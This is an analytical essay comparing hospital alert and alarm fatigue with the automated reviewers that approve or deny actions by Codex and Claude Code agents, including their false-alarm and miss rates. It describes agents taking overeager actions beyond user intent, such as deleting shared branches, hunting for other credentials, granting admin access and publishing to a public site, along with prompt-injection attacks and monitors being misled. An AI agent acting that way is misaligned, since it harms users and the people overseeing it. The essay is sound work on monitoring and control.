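Doctors gave far more weight to serious overdose warnings than to serious drug interaction warnings. One possible reason is that an overdose alert often reveals a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, which the doctor recognises at once. Many interactions, however, are deliberate. For example, a cardiologist may combine two drugs that slow the heart because the patient needs a slower heart rate.

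Tiers also depend on agreement about what belongs in them. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. One expert on its panel argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative drug exists. An easy alternative is a good reason to interrupt, because the doctor loses little by switching, but it does not make the original combination more dangerous. In the formula for the value of a review, it lowers $B$, the benefit lost by refusing, and does not change $L$. If severity grades include such judgements, people who agree about the harm can still disagree about the grade.

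The top tier can also contain too many alerts. At King Abdulaziz Medical City in Jeddah, anyone who overrode a "red" alert had to enter a comment. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* counted 11,350 overridden red alerts there in the last four months of 2020, or about 93 a day. Staff probably gave little thought to most of those comments.

### Required reasons and hard stops

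Requiring a reason is meant to make people think before they override an alert. Van der Sijs tested whether trainee doctors' reasons were sound by having them enter 36 orders for six invented patients in a noisy room. The trainees did not know that the study was about alerts. They handled 30% of the alerts incorrectly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for a wrong reason. They often justified an override by saying that someone was monitoring the patient, but named a test that would not have detected the problem.

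A menu that offers "patient being monitored" would have accepted that answer. Van der Sijs recommends that the software check whether anyone has ordered the right test. Similarly, when a reviewer approves a deletion because "there's a backup", an agent's harness could check whether the backup exists and when it was made.

Hard stops work without the clinician's attention, but they also block legitimate exceptions. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes a trial of a hard stop on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians could get past the block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. These options matter because the person who set the rule cannot foresee every patient. One system in the 2006 review never let doctors override a penicillin allergy alert, even though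 allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct. A hard stop is safest when no legitimate exception exists and the facts that trigger it are reliable.

### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors produce a large number of warnings when nobody has to justify each one. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

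Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using all the heart tracings and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% were false. A single patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of these alarms, which could skew the overall rate. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

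The hospital gave its loudest alarm level to three of the six rhythms, including a stopped heart. About 82% of the 4,811 alarms for those three were false. The severity of these rhythms justified loud alarms but didn't make the alarms accurate. The study examined only alarms that occurred, so it can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

Many true alarms did not call for action either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode automatically. Only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed 93% of these alarms, but it would also have delayed the alarm by half a minute in every emergency. Drew and colleagues considered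 that too extreme and preferred a ten-second delay, which would have removed 85%.

Default settings also caused unnecessary alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should prompt staff to raise the limit, and should report an irregular rhythm only when it starts or stops. Similarly, an agent's fortieth request to write to the same folder gives the reviewer no new information unless the folder, the data or the task has changed.

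### Setting priority by harm and time

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, adds time to severity. Its guidance, reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, tells manufacturers to set an alarm's priority mainly by how severe the harm would be if nobody responded and how quickly it would begin. Manufacturers should also consider how reliably the alarm detects the problem. Take a patient whose heart stops and another whose pump stops delivering routine fluids:

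| | Stopped heart | Failed fluid pump |
|---|---|---|
| Time until injury | Seconds to several minutes | Many minutes to hours |
| Category | Immediate | Delayed |
| Priority | High | Below high |
| What a nurse should do | Leave the current task at once | Fit the repair into the current work |

If the second patient were so frail that a long interruption in fluids could be fatal, the worst outcome would be death in both cases, and a severity score alone would put both alarms at the top. The pump alarm still would not need high priority, because the guidance reserves that for problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes. *When is an Alarm not an Alarm* (O'Brien, 2018) describes a draft amendment to the standard that similarly linked priority to the nurse's work, with high priority meaning interrupting that work and medium priority meaning a change of plan.

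The guidance also recommends giving each alarm the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. For harm that develops too fast for anyone to respond, it calls for automatic protection instead of a louder alarm.

The standard doesn't assign priorities to particular alarms, and hospitals can treat the same alarm in opposite ways. Drew and colleagues counted 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a usually harmless rhythm that needs no treatment. About 95% were false and none accompanied a cardiac arrest, so their hospital made the alarm silent. Another hospital had raised the same alarm to the highest level so that nurses would look at it.

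An action paused for approval does no harm while it waits. The medical rule therefore fits better when an agent has already acted and someone may still be able to limit the damage, such as by taking down a public link before anyone copies the file.

### Reducing alerts without losing the useful ones

When a hospital cuts its alerts, the remaining ones must still identify the patients at risk. In response to complaints, the national database narrowed its rules for alerts about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Van der Sijs, at Erasmus, tested the new rules on 49 patients who had heart tracings from before and after an overridden alert. The new rules would have removed 53% of the alerts but identified only 47% of the patients whose tracings showed a dangerous change.

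Deleting 53% of the alerts at random would have worked about as well. The new rules still left out most of the risk factors unrelated to the drugs, such as age, sex and potassium level, so they contained little information for selecting alerts better than chance. Only about 15 patients were at risk, which makes the exact percentage uncertain, but the result was enough for the hospital to decide against adopting the new rules.

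A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. At randomly assigned times, the units switched to alerts only for drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses given. This is stronger evidence than a fall in alerts because it measures what patients received, although it doesn't measure how many injuries were prevented.

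Newer systems use machine learning to look for prescriptions that don't fit the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested one called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions. It raised alerts on only 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. However, some of the accepted changes added a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the drug, and the study had no comparison group.

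*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) claims that MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The increase could be in total changes or in changes per alert. Doctors on one hospital ward acted on 43% of MedAware's alerts. If the same share applies here, an increase in total changes would mean doctors had acted on only about one in 1,900 of the old alerts, which is hard to believe. An increase in changes per alert would mean they had acted on about 5%, which is typical of older systems.

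On the second reading, 10,000 old alerts would have led to about 540 changes and the 100 alerts that replaced them to 43, so corrections would have fallen by over 90%. Many of the lost corrections may have been trivial, and MedAware also finds errors that rules miss. At two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. But we can't tell from a high acceptance rate what happened to the errors that no longer trigger an alert. The same problem arises if an agent's approval system stops prompting people about most actions and its designers measure only the prompts that remain.

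Evidence on how alerts affect patients' health is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) assessed 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against bias. Only 12 of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes, although a winter wave of infections can alter both prescribing and injuries.

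Research on monitor alarms likewise shows that hospitals can interrupt staff less often, but provides much less evidence that patients are safer as a result. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that programmes combining several measures were associated with fewer alarms that needed no action and with safer monitoring. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) reported improvements among anaesthesia staff at a single site, but also reported that effects on patients still needed to be measured.

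### Giving the software more context

Many false alarms come from missing facts, which a severity grade cannot supply. For example, starting an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug, can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in someone who already takes a diuretic. Starting the drugs in the opposite order is much safer. The Dutch database records this difference, but several prescribing systems could not use it and gave the same alert in both cases.

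An alert can also leave out the right response. Some drugs are safe together only if the patient takes them a few hours apart. At Erasmus, the alert for such a pair let doctors stop the old drug, cancel the new one or override the alert, but not change the time. When a doctor sensibly confirmed the order and then corrected the time, the log recorded an override. The software also ignored the times already entered, so 17% of these alerts concerned correct prescriptions.

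Nurses prevented many of the resulting errors. Doctors prescribed about equally badly in both groups of wards, but nurses gave the drugs too close together in 23.6% of cases on wards that had earlier received training and a table of the required intervals, compared with 54.4% on other wards. The nurses could use the information when they needed it. An approval prompt should likewise go to someone who can act on it.

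Van der Sijs also compared six Dutch prescribing systems that all used the national database, testing them on 29 situations that should trigger an alert and 19 that should not. The systems gave 38% to 79% of the necessary alerts and correctly gave no alert in 11% to 84% of the other situations. They ranked in the same order on both measures, so the system with the fewest false alarms also had the fewest misses. The better systems made fuller use of the information in the database. Raising a severity cut-off could not have improved both measures, because it removes useful alerts along with useless ones.

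## Judging whether an action was authorised

It is often unclear whether the user wanted an agent to take a particular action. Severity ratings deliberately leave this out, so an approval system has to judge it separately before running the action, blocking it or asking someone. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have automated reviewers that make this judgement, and both companies have published their reviewers' error rates.

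### What a reviewer needs to know

The easiest thing to check is whether a rule already covers the action. OpenAI (2026) describes the rules for its own engineers' use of Codex. The agent may list and view pull requests without approval, may not contact the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar websites. Ordinary software can apply such rules by matching the start of a command or the name of a site, so people don't have to judge the same case again.

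If no rule applies, the reviewer has to compare what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. Anthropic and its staff ran into these mismatches:

| What the user wanted | What the agent tried to do | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete every remote branch that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the job with the most similar name | It may have been the wrong job, or someone else's |
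| A task that stopped at a login error | Search settings files for other credentials | Those credentials may have been issued for other work |
| Read-only access to billing | Grant full administrative control of the account | The grant went far beyond the request |

The billing case is the only one in which the user's words settle whether the action was authorised. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and "old branches" could mean the user's own or the ones colleagues share. The agent had to guess, and it chose the reading that would do more damage if wrong.

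Inferred consent means treating something the user said or did as permission for an action they did not name. Agents need it because someone who asks for a bug fix hasn't listed the files to open or the tests to run, and would soon tire of confirming each one. It becomes a problem when the agent infers permission for a severe action from a broad request, because a phrase like "clean up" can describe both harmless and destructive actions.

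An action can also be authorised when its target is unclear, as with the message to one of two Sams. The user with several jobs who said "cancel my job" certainly wanted one cancelled, and could have picked the right one from a list in seconds.

Authorisation is only one part of review need, so an action may need review even when permission is clear and the target is certain. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a storage folder, names it exactly, and believes nobody needs it, but a colleague's billing program reads from it once a month. If asked again, the user would still approve the deletion, but the colleague would immediately object. In the formula for the value of a review, $p$ stays high despite the clear request, and the catch rate $d$ is close to zero if the user reviews the action and close to 1 if the colleague does.

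### Codex drops its single risk score

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the default sandbox lets the agent read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but not use the network. The agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits, for instance to edit a file outside that folder or download something. By default, the request goes to the user.

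In March 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option to send these requests to a second agent instead. That agent gave each request one risk score from 0 to 100, and Codex approved the request only if the score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the software change that introduced the option. A timeout, a malformed answer or any other error in the review counted as a refusal.

If the reviewer gives only a risk score, a user's permission can affect the decision only by changing that score. Suppose deleting a test database would score 90 because a week of results would be lost. If the user has named the database and asked for its deletion, the action should probably run, but the reviewer can allow it only by scoring it below 80. OpenAI soon told the reviewer to do much the same thing, by marking explicitly requested actions as low or medium risk. The logged risk is then too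 low for the possible damage, as it is with Pan and Hou's flag for headquarters staff.

Later versions of the reviewer record the judgements separately. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* lists four fields: a status such as approved or denied, a risk level from low to critical, a level of user authorisation from unknown to high, and a written rationale. OpenAI confirms in its documentation that a review can show the risk level and the authorisation assessment beside the status. It also gives the rule that combines them:

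| Risk level | Too little authorisation | Enough authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can run if policy allows | Can run if policy allows |
| High | Denied | Can run unless a deny rule matches |
| Critical | Denied | Denied |

Authorisation changes the result only for high-risk actions. This is sensible at the top of the scale, where the rule denies the action whatever the user wants, but less convincing at the bottom. In Pochampally's calendar test, the user asked the agent only to look for conflicts, but the agent could have moved a meeting anyway. A reviewer would probably rate that edit low-risk, so this rule would allow it unless the organisation's own policy was stricter.

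The table also has no cell for asking the user. A denial goes back to the main agent, which must find a safer method or stop and ask. The agent gets a denial whether the reviewer is unsure which of two jobs the user meant or certain that the action is unacceptable. The rationale can explain the difference, but the agent whose action was refused then decides whether to involve a person.

The separate fields help anyone who reads the log later. If the user confirmed the request, a denial marked "high risk, low authorisation" could become an approval, but one marked "critical risk, high authorisation" could not. Under the old system, the two might have scored 85 and 95, which would suggest that they differ only in degree.

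Separate fields for risk and authorisation don't guarantee independent judgements, because the same model fills in both after reading the same material. An alarming command may make the user's permission look weaker, or a clear instruction may make the command look safer. Kudum and colleagues found a similar effect in code reviewers, whose probability estimates changed with the stakes. OpenAI could check for this effect by changing only the user's instruction in a set of test cases and seeing whether the risk level stays the same.

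### What the Codex figures show

OpenAI calls the current feature Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside the company:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
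| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so three interruptions is a 240-fold reduction. The researchers put the general figure at roughly 200-fold, but warn that the proportions depend on the work and on how an organisation sets up the sandbox.

The sandbox settles 93% of the actions by limiting what a command can reach, without rating either harm or authorisation. If too many mundane requests come up for review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends moving the sandbox's boundary, for example by adding a scratch folder, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving them.

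This flow shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but it gives little evidence about whether Auto-review stops harm. Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. If all 720 requests were harmless, a reviewer that wrongly refused 0.9% of them would issue six or seven denials, so all seven denials in the example could be false alarms. But some of the user-approved requests that the reviewer refused may have been harmful, in which case it was right to refuse them.

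To gather evidence on harm, OpenAI ran the reviewer on sets of dangerous actions. Most of these actions were at least partly artificial because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few real ones. An overeager action goes beyond what the user wanted in an effort to finish the task. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent serves an attacker instead of the user.

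| Test | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running outside code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The MonitoringBench figure is the most generous because it counts a whole session as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. An agent could do real damage before the rejected action. In the prompt-injection test, where the figure fell from 99.3% to 90.2%, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block. OpenAI's researchers often agreed, so some of these misses may be labelling errors.

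The reviewer at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user intended, but gave no separate scores for the two. They also report that their own testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving a command. Auto-review evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from doing harm inside the sandbox.

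### How Claude Code's auto mode reads a request

Auto mode in Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, rather than relying on a single boundary like the Codex sandbox. Actions in the lowest tier run immediately because they use tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, or match a permission rule the user has set. The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else falls in the third tier and goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project, and starting further agents to do part of the work.

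Permission rules are a form of consent, and users can easily make them too broad. Someone who allows every command beginning with `python`, perhaps to stop prompts about one test, has in effect approved any Python program the agent may write. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had such a rule. Auto mode ignores rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

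The reviewer checks each action it receives against more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software already declared in the project. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action.

Anthropic's strict instructions for that last step treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. Most of the times an agent opens a file never reach the reviewer, and applying this standard to all of them would be unworkable.

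Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic withholds the results because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. This makes an action harder to judge when its target is uncertain. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up. Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns the job, but it is also more exposed to anything planted in those outputs.

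Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs on a set of overeager actions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer less accurate, possibly because it had more to read and saw more of the agent's framing. With the user's messages removed, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. It could judge from the tool calls what an action would do, but had almost no evidence of whether the user had asked for it.

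Delegation can make an unauthorised action look authorised. When the main agent gives part of a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the main agent decides by itself to delete old records and delegates the deletion, a reviewer that has only the subagent's session will see a clear instruction to delete them. Auto mode therefore also reviews the instruction when the main agent issues it, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It checks again when the subagent finishes and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

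### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Auto mode's reviewer has a fast filter and a slower check. The fast filter answers only yes or no, and Anthropic told it to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic measured both steps in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
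|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 harmless actions, the slower check would cut false alarms from 850 to 40. It examines only actions that the fast filter has blocked, so it can release those actions but can't block any others, and some rise in misses was likely. About nine of the 52 overeager actions (17%) got through, compared with three or four after the fast filter alone. More than half of the final misses were therefore actions that the fast filter had blocked and the slower check then released.

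In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but mistook something in the session for consent. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing, or had approved a similar action earlier, which doesn't cover the new one. Only the slower check writes out its reasoning, so the fast filter had probably blocked these actions before the slower check wrongly allowed them.

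More reasoning about harm would not have helped in those cases, because the reviewer had already judged the harm correctly. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions about consent and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Any stricter wording presumably also blocks actions that users did request but worded loosely, as ordinary users do most of the time.

The evidence behind this finding is thin, though. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. If they were the nine in this test, "most" could mean five. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same 52 actions, so 6.6% is probably optimistic. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

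The value of the slower check depends on how common overeager actions are and how much they cost. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through one more overeager action. If each false alarm costs 50 cents in delay and computing, the check saves about \$405. That saving justifies the check if the extra overeager action costs \$50 to repair, but not if it deletes a production database.

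A designer could therefore let the slower check release mild actions on inferred consent, but release severe ones only if the user had named the action and its target. The reviewer could quote the words it relies on, and ordinary code could confirm that they appear in the user's messages. This would stop the reviewer from relying on invented quotes, but it could still read too much into a real one. Neither company reports testing this design.

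### Hard denials

By August 2026, Anthropic had made user consent irrelevant for some actions in auto mode. It lists sending code or secrets outside the user's environment as a hard denial, meaning the reviewer should refuse even if the user asked for it. Organisations can add their own rules. A user who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

If a reviewer often recognises a leak but wrongly believes the user allowed it, a rule that ignores permission prevents that mistake. The rule does not help when the reviewer fails to recognise the leak. It also makes some legitimate work harder, since a user who wants to send a log file to an outside support team may have to do it by hand. That inconvenience is reasonable if such requests are rare and a leak would be permanent.

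Some hard denials are firmer than others because they depend less on a model's judgement. OpenAI's network software can block every connection to Pastebin just by comparing names. To block leaks of secrets, Anthropic's reviewer relies on a model to decide what counts as a secret and whether the destination is outside the organisation. Auto mode's check on who can see a repository helps, but a model still has to decide whether the code belongs there.

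When a user disputes a denial, Codex lets them approve the action from a list of up to ten recent denials, according to OpenAI. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. The reviewer still checks the retry, now with the user's explicit permission instead of a phrase to interpret, and can refuse again if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Consent stays separate from harm because the user can correct the reviewer's judgement of what they wanted but cannot lower the recorded risk.

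### When control returns to a person

Both systems return a denial to the agent with an explanation and tell it not to work around the refusal. Both also limit how often this can happen.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive denials | 3 | 3 |
| Total denials | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn | 20 in a session |
| What happens next | The current turn stops with a warning | The user approves actions manually |

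If no user is present, auto mode ends the session. A turn in Codex is the work Codex does in response to one user message.

The limit of 20 total denials would be impractical without a low false-alarm rate. At 0.4%, an agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless actions. At the fast filter's 8.5%, it would take about 235, which a busy agent could reach in an afternoon. Three denials in a row are more informative because they should almost never happen by chance at the lower rate. They usually mean that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer rejects, rightly or wrongly.

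A count of denials is still a crude guide to when a person is needed. If auto mode blocks the cancellation of the job with the similar name, the agent should ask the user at once, because one short answer would settle it. If an agent instead tries three different ways to send a password file to an outside server, the count brings in a person whose only useful task is to investigate why the agent keeps trying. The agent may also ask the user sooner. In an example from Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

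### Changes since the first results

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI has extended the idea beyond coding. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces always-on agents that work across a person's apps, with rules the user can set and a separate check before the agent acts. If these rules are specific, they could reduce the need to infer consent.

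Auto mode has also improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about the repository and clearer rules for handling data. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

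The results on the second set are good evidence that the improvement was general, since Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to that set. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in March came from helpful agents exceeding loose instructions. Better information about a repository doesn't settle what a user meant by "clean up". Anthropic also gives no new false-alarm rate, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of every kind. In a later test with 1,053 paid participants, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous, so they barely tested whether it can judge what a user has consented to.

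The only published comparison of the two products deals with prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times against each model, using the versions available in July 2026:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

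These results reflect the models more than their reviewers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and attacks succeeded about 69% less often with it on. But turning it on also restores the sandbox that full-access mode removes, which may explain some of the reduction. The attacks were designed against an older Claude model that was not in the test, which may have made them less effective against OpenAI's models. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, so the figure for Codex may be out of date.

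### Telling the two kinds of mistake apart

In most of its published misses, Auto mode's reviewer recognised the danger but misread the user's permission. Auto-review's extra misses in the wider prompt-injection test came mostly from judging the harm too mild to block. These results show that a reviewer can misjudge either harm or permission while judging the other correctly. They come from different tests on different systems, so they don't show which reviewer is better at either judgement.

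Suppose a force-push after "clean up the PR" goes ahead and wipes out a colleague's work. What the organisation should change depends on which judgement failed:

| Entry in the log | Likely mistake | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, high authorisation | The reviewer took "clean up" as permission to rewrite shared history | The instructions for reading consent |
| Low risk, low authorisation | The reviewer didn't realise that colleagues shared the branch | The facts it receives about the repository |
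| Risk score of 62 | Could be either | Someone has to read the whole session first |

Raising caution overall would prevent this accident in all three cases, but it would also block many harmless actions. With separate fields, an organisation can pick out every approval marked high risk and high authorisation, then check whether the user's words covered the action. This takes far less work than rereading every approval, and it targets the mistake Anthropic found most often.

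A team can also make this diagnosis without separate ratings. Anthropic found its consent problem even though, in its published description of auto mode, the reviewer gives a decision and reasons but no separate scores. For a handful of misses, reading the reasons is enough, and may reveal more than two labels would. Labels are useful for counting and comparing thousands of decisions, or for checking whether a new model has become worse at one judgement while improving at the other.

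A record that makes mistakes easier to trace may not prevent more of them. OpenAI has not published results comparing its old single score with its newer fields on the same actions, and Anthropic has not compared the two designs either. The closest evidence is an Anthropic trial in which letting the reviewer read the user's messages as well as tool calls gave it evidence of consent and prevented needless blocks, but made it miss more harm. A fair comparison would give the same model the same evidence, ask for one score in one run and two ratings in another, adjust both to produce the same number of false alarms, and count the harmful actions each allowed.

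## What people catch when asked to approve

Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. To judge that rate, a designer needs to know how many of the same actions a person would have missed.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

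The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the two counts where the person and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

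Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6% here. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands instead of six.

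The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed level. If a review costs \$10, the expected loss needed to justify one rises from about \$59 to \$200. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who approve without reading will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. Some of the drop could therefore reflect differences between testers rather than individual testers getting worse.

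With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. A tester who assumed the project was disposable had little reason to be careful, unlike an engineer working on a live payments system. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more likely to catch it. So the rate for working developers could be higher or lower.

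Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is occasionally attentive. An organisation would gain from picking out careful people as reviewers only if some people are reliably careful.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Someone who refuses 5% of all prompts at random will catch about 5% of the dangerous ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in normal use. If the testers refused ordinary commands at that rate, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones by the end of a long session.

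### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, for the same reason that a high override rate is weak evidence in hospitals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful request and no others will approve 99.9%, which is more than these users do.

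Users can also supervise an agent without refusing anything. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that users who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. The approval rate doesn't include those interruptions. Cosmic, a software company, relays Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop, but this is weak evidence of what those people would catch, since a tester who approved the dangerous command was also in the loop.

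A planted case is better evidence because the experimenter knows the right answer and how many harmful requests there were. The 143 refusals are out of 1,053, while nobody knows how many of the prompts that users approved were harmful. However, an organisation would need about 180 planted requests to estimate a catch rate near 14% to within five percentage points, and those requests would have to resemble the mistakes its agents make.

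Users' settings are further evidence of how willing they are to review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether those percentages are of all users or only of users with rules, so between about a quarter and a half of users have such a broad rule.

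Among users, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. If harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, and users who still see prompts catch 13.6% of them as the testers did, the catch rate across all sessions is only about 10%. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards turning checks off entirely.

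Turning off approval prompts can be reasonable for an agent that works in a disposable container with no network access. But a designer who adds prompts should expect some users to turn them all off, including the few that matter.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for single commands. It is tempting to conclude that people read plans and ignore commands, but some of the gap may be arithmetic. A plan contains many choices, and one bad choice is enough to send it back. If a user objects to each choice 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a plan with 16 choices is

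$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

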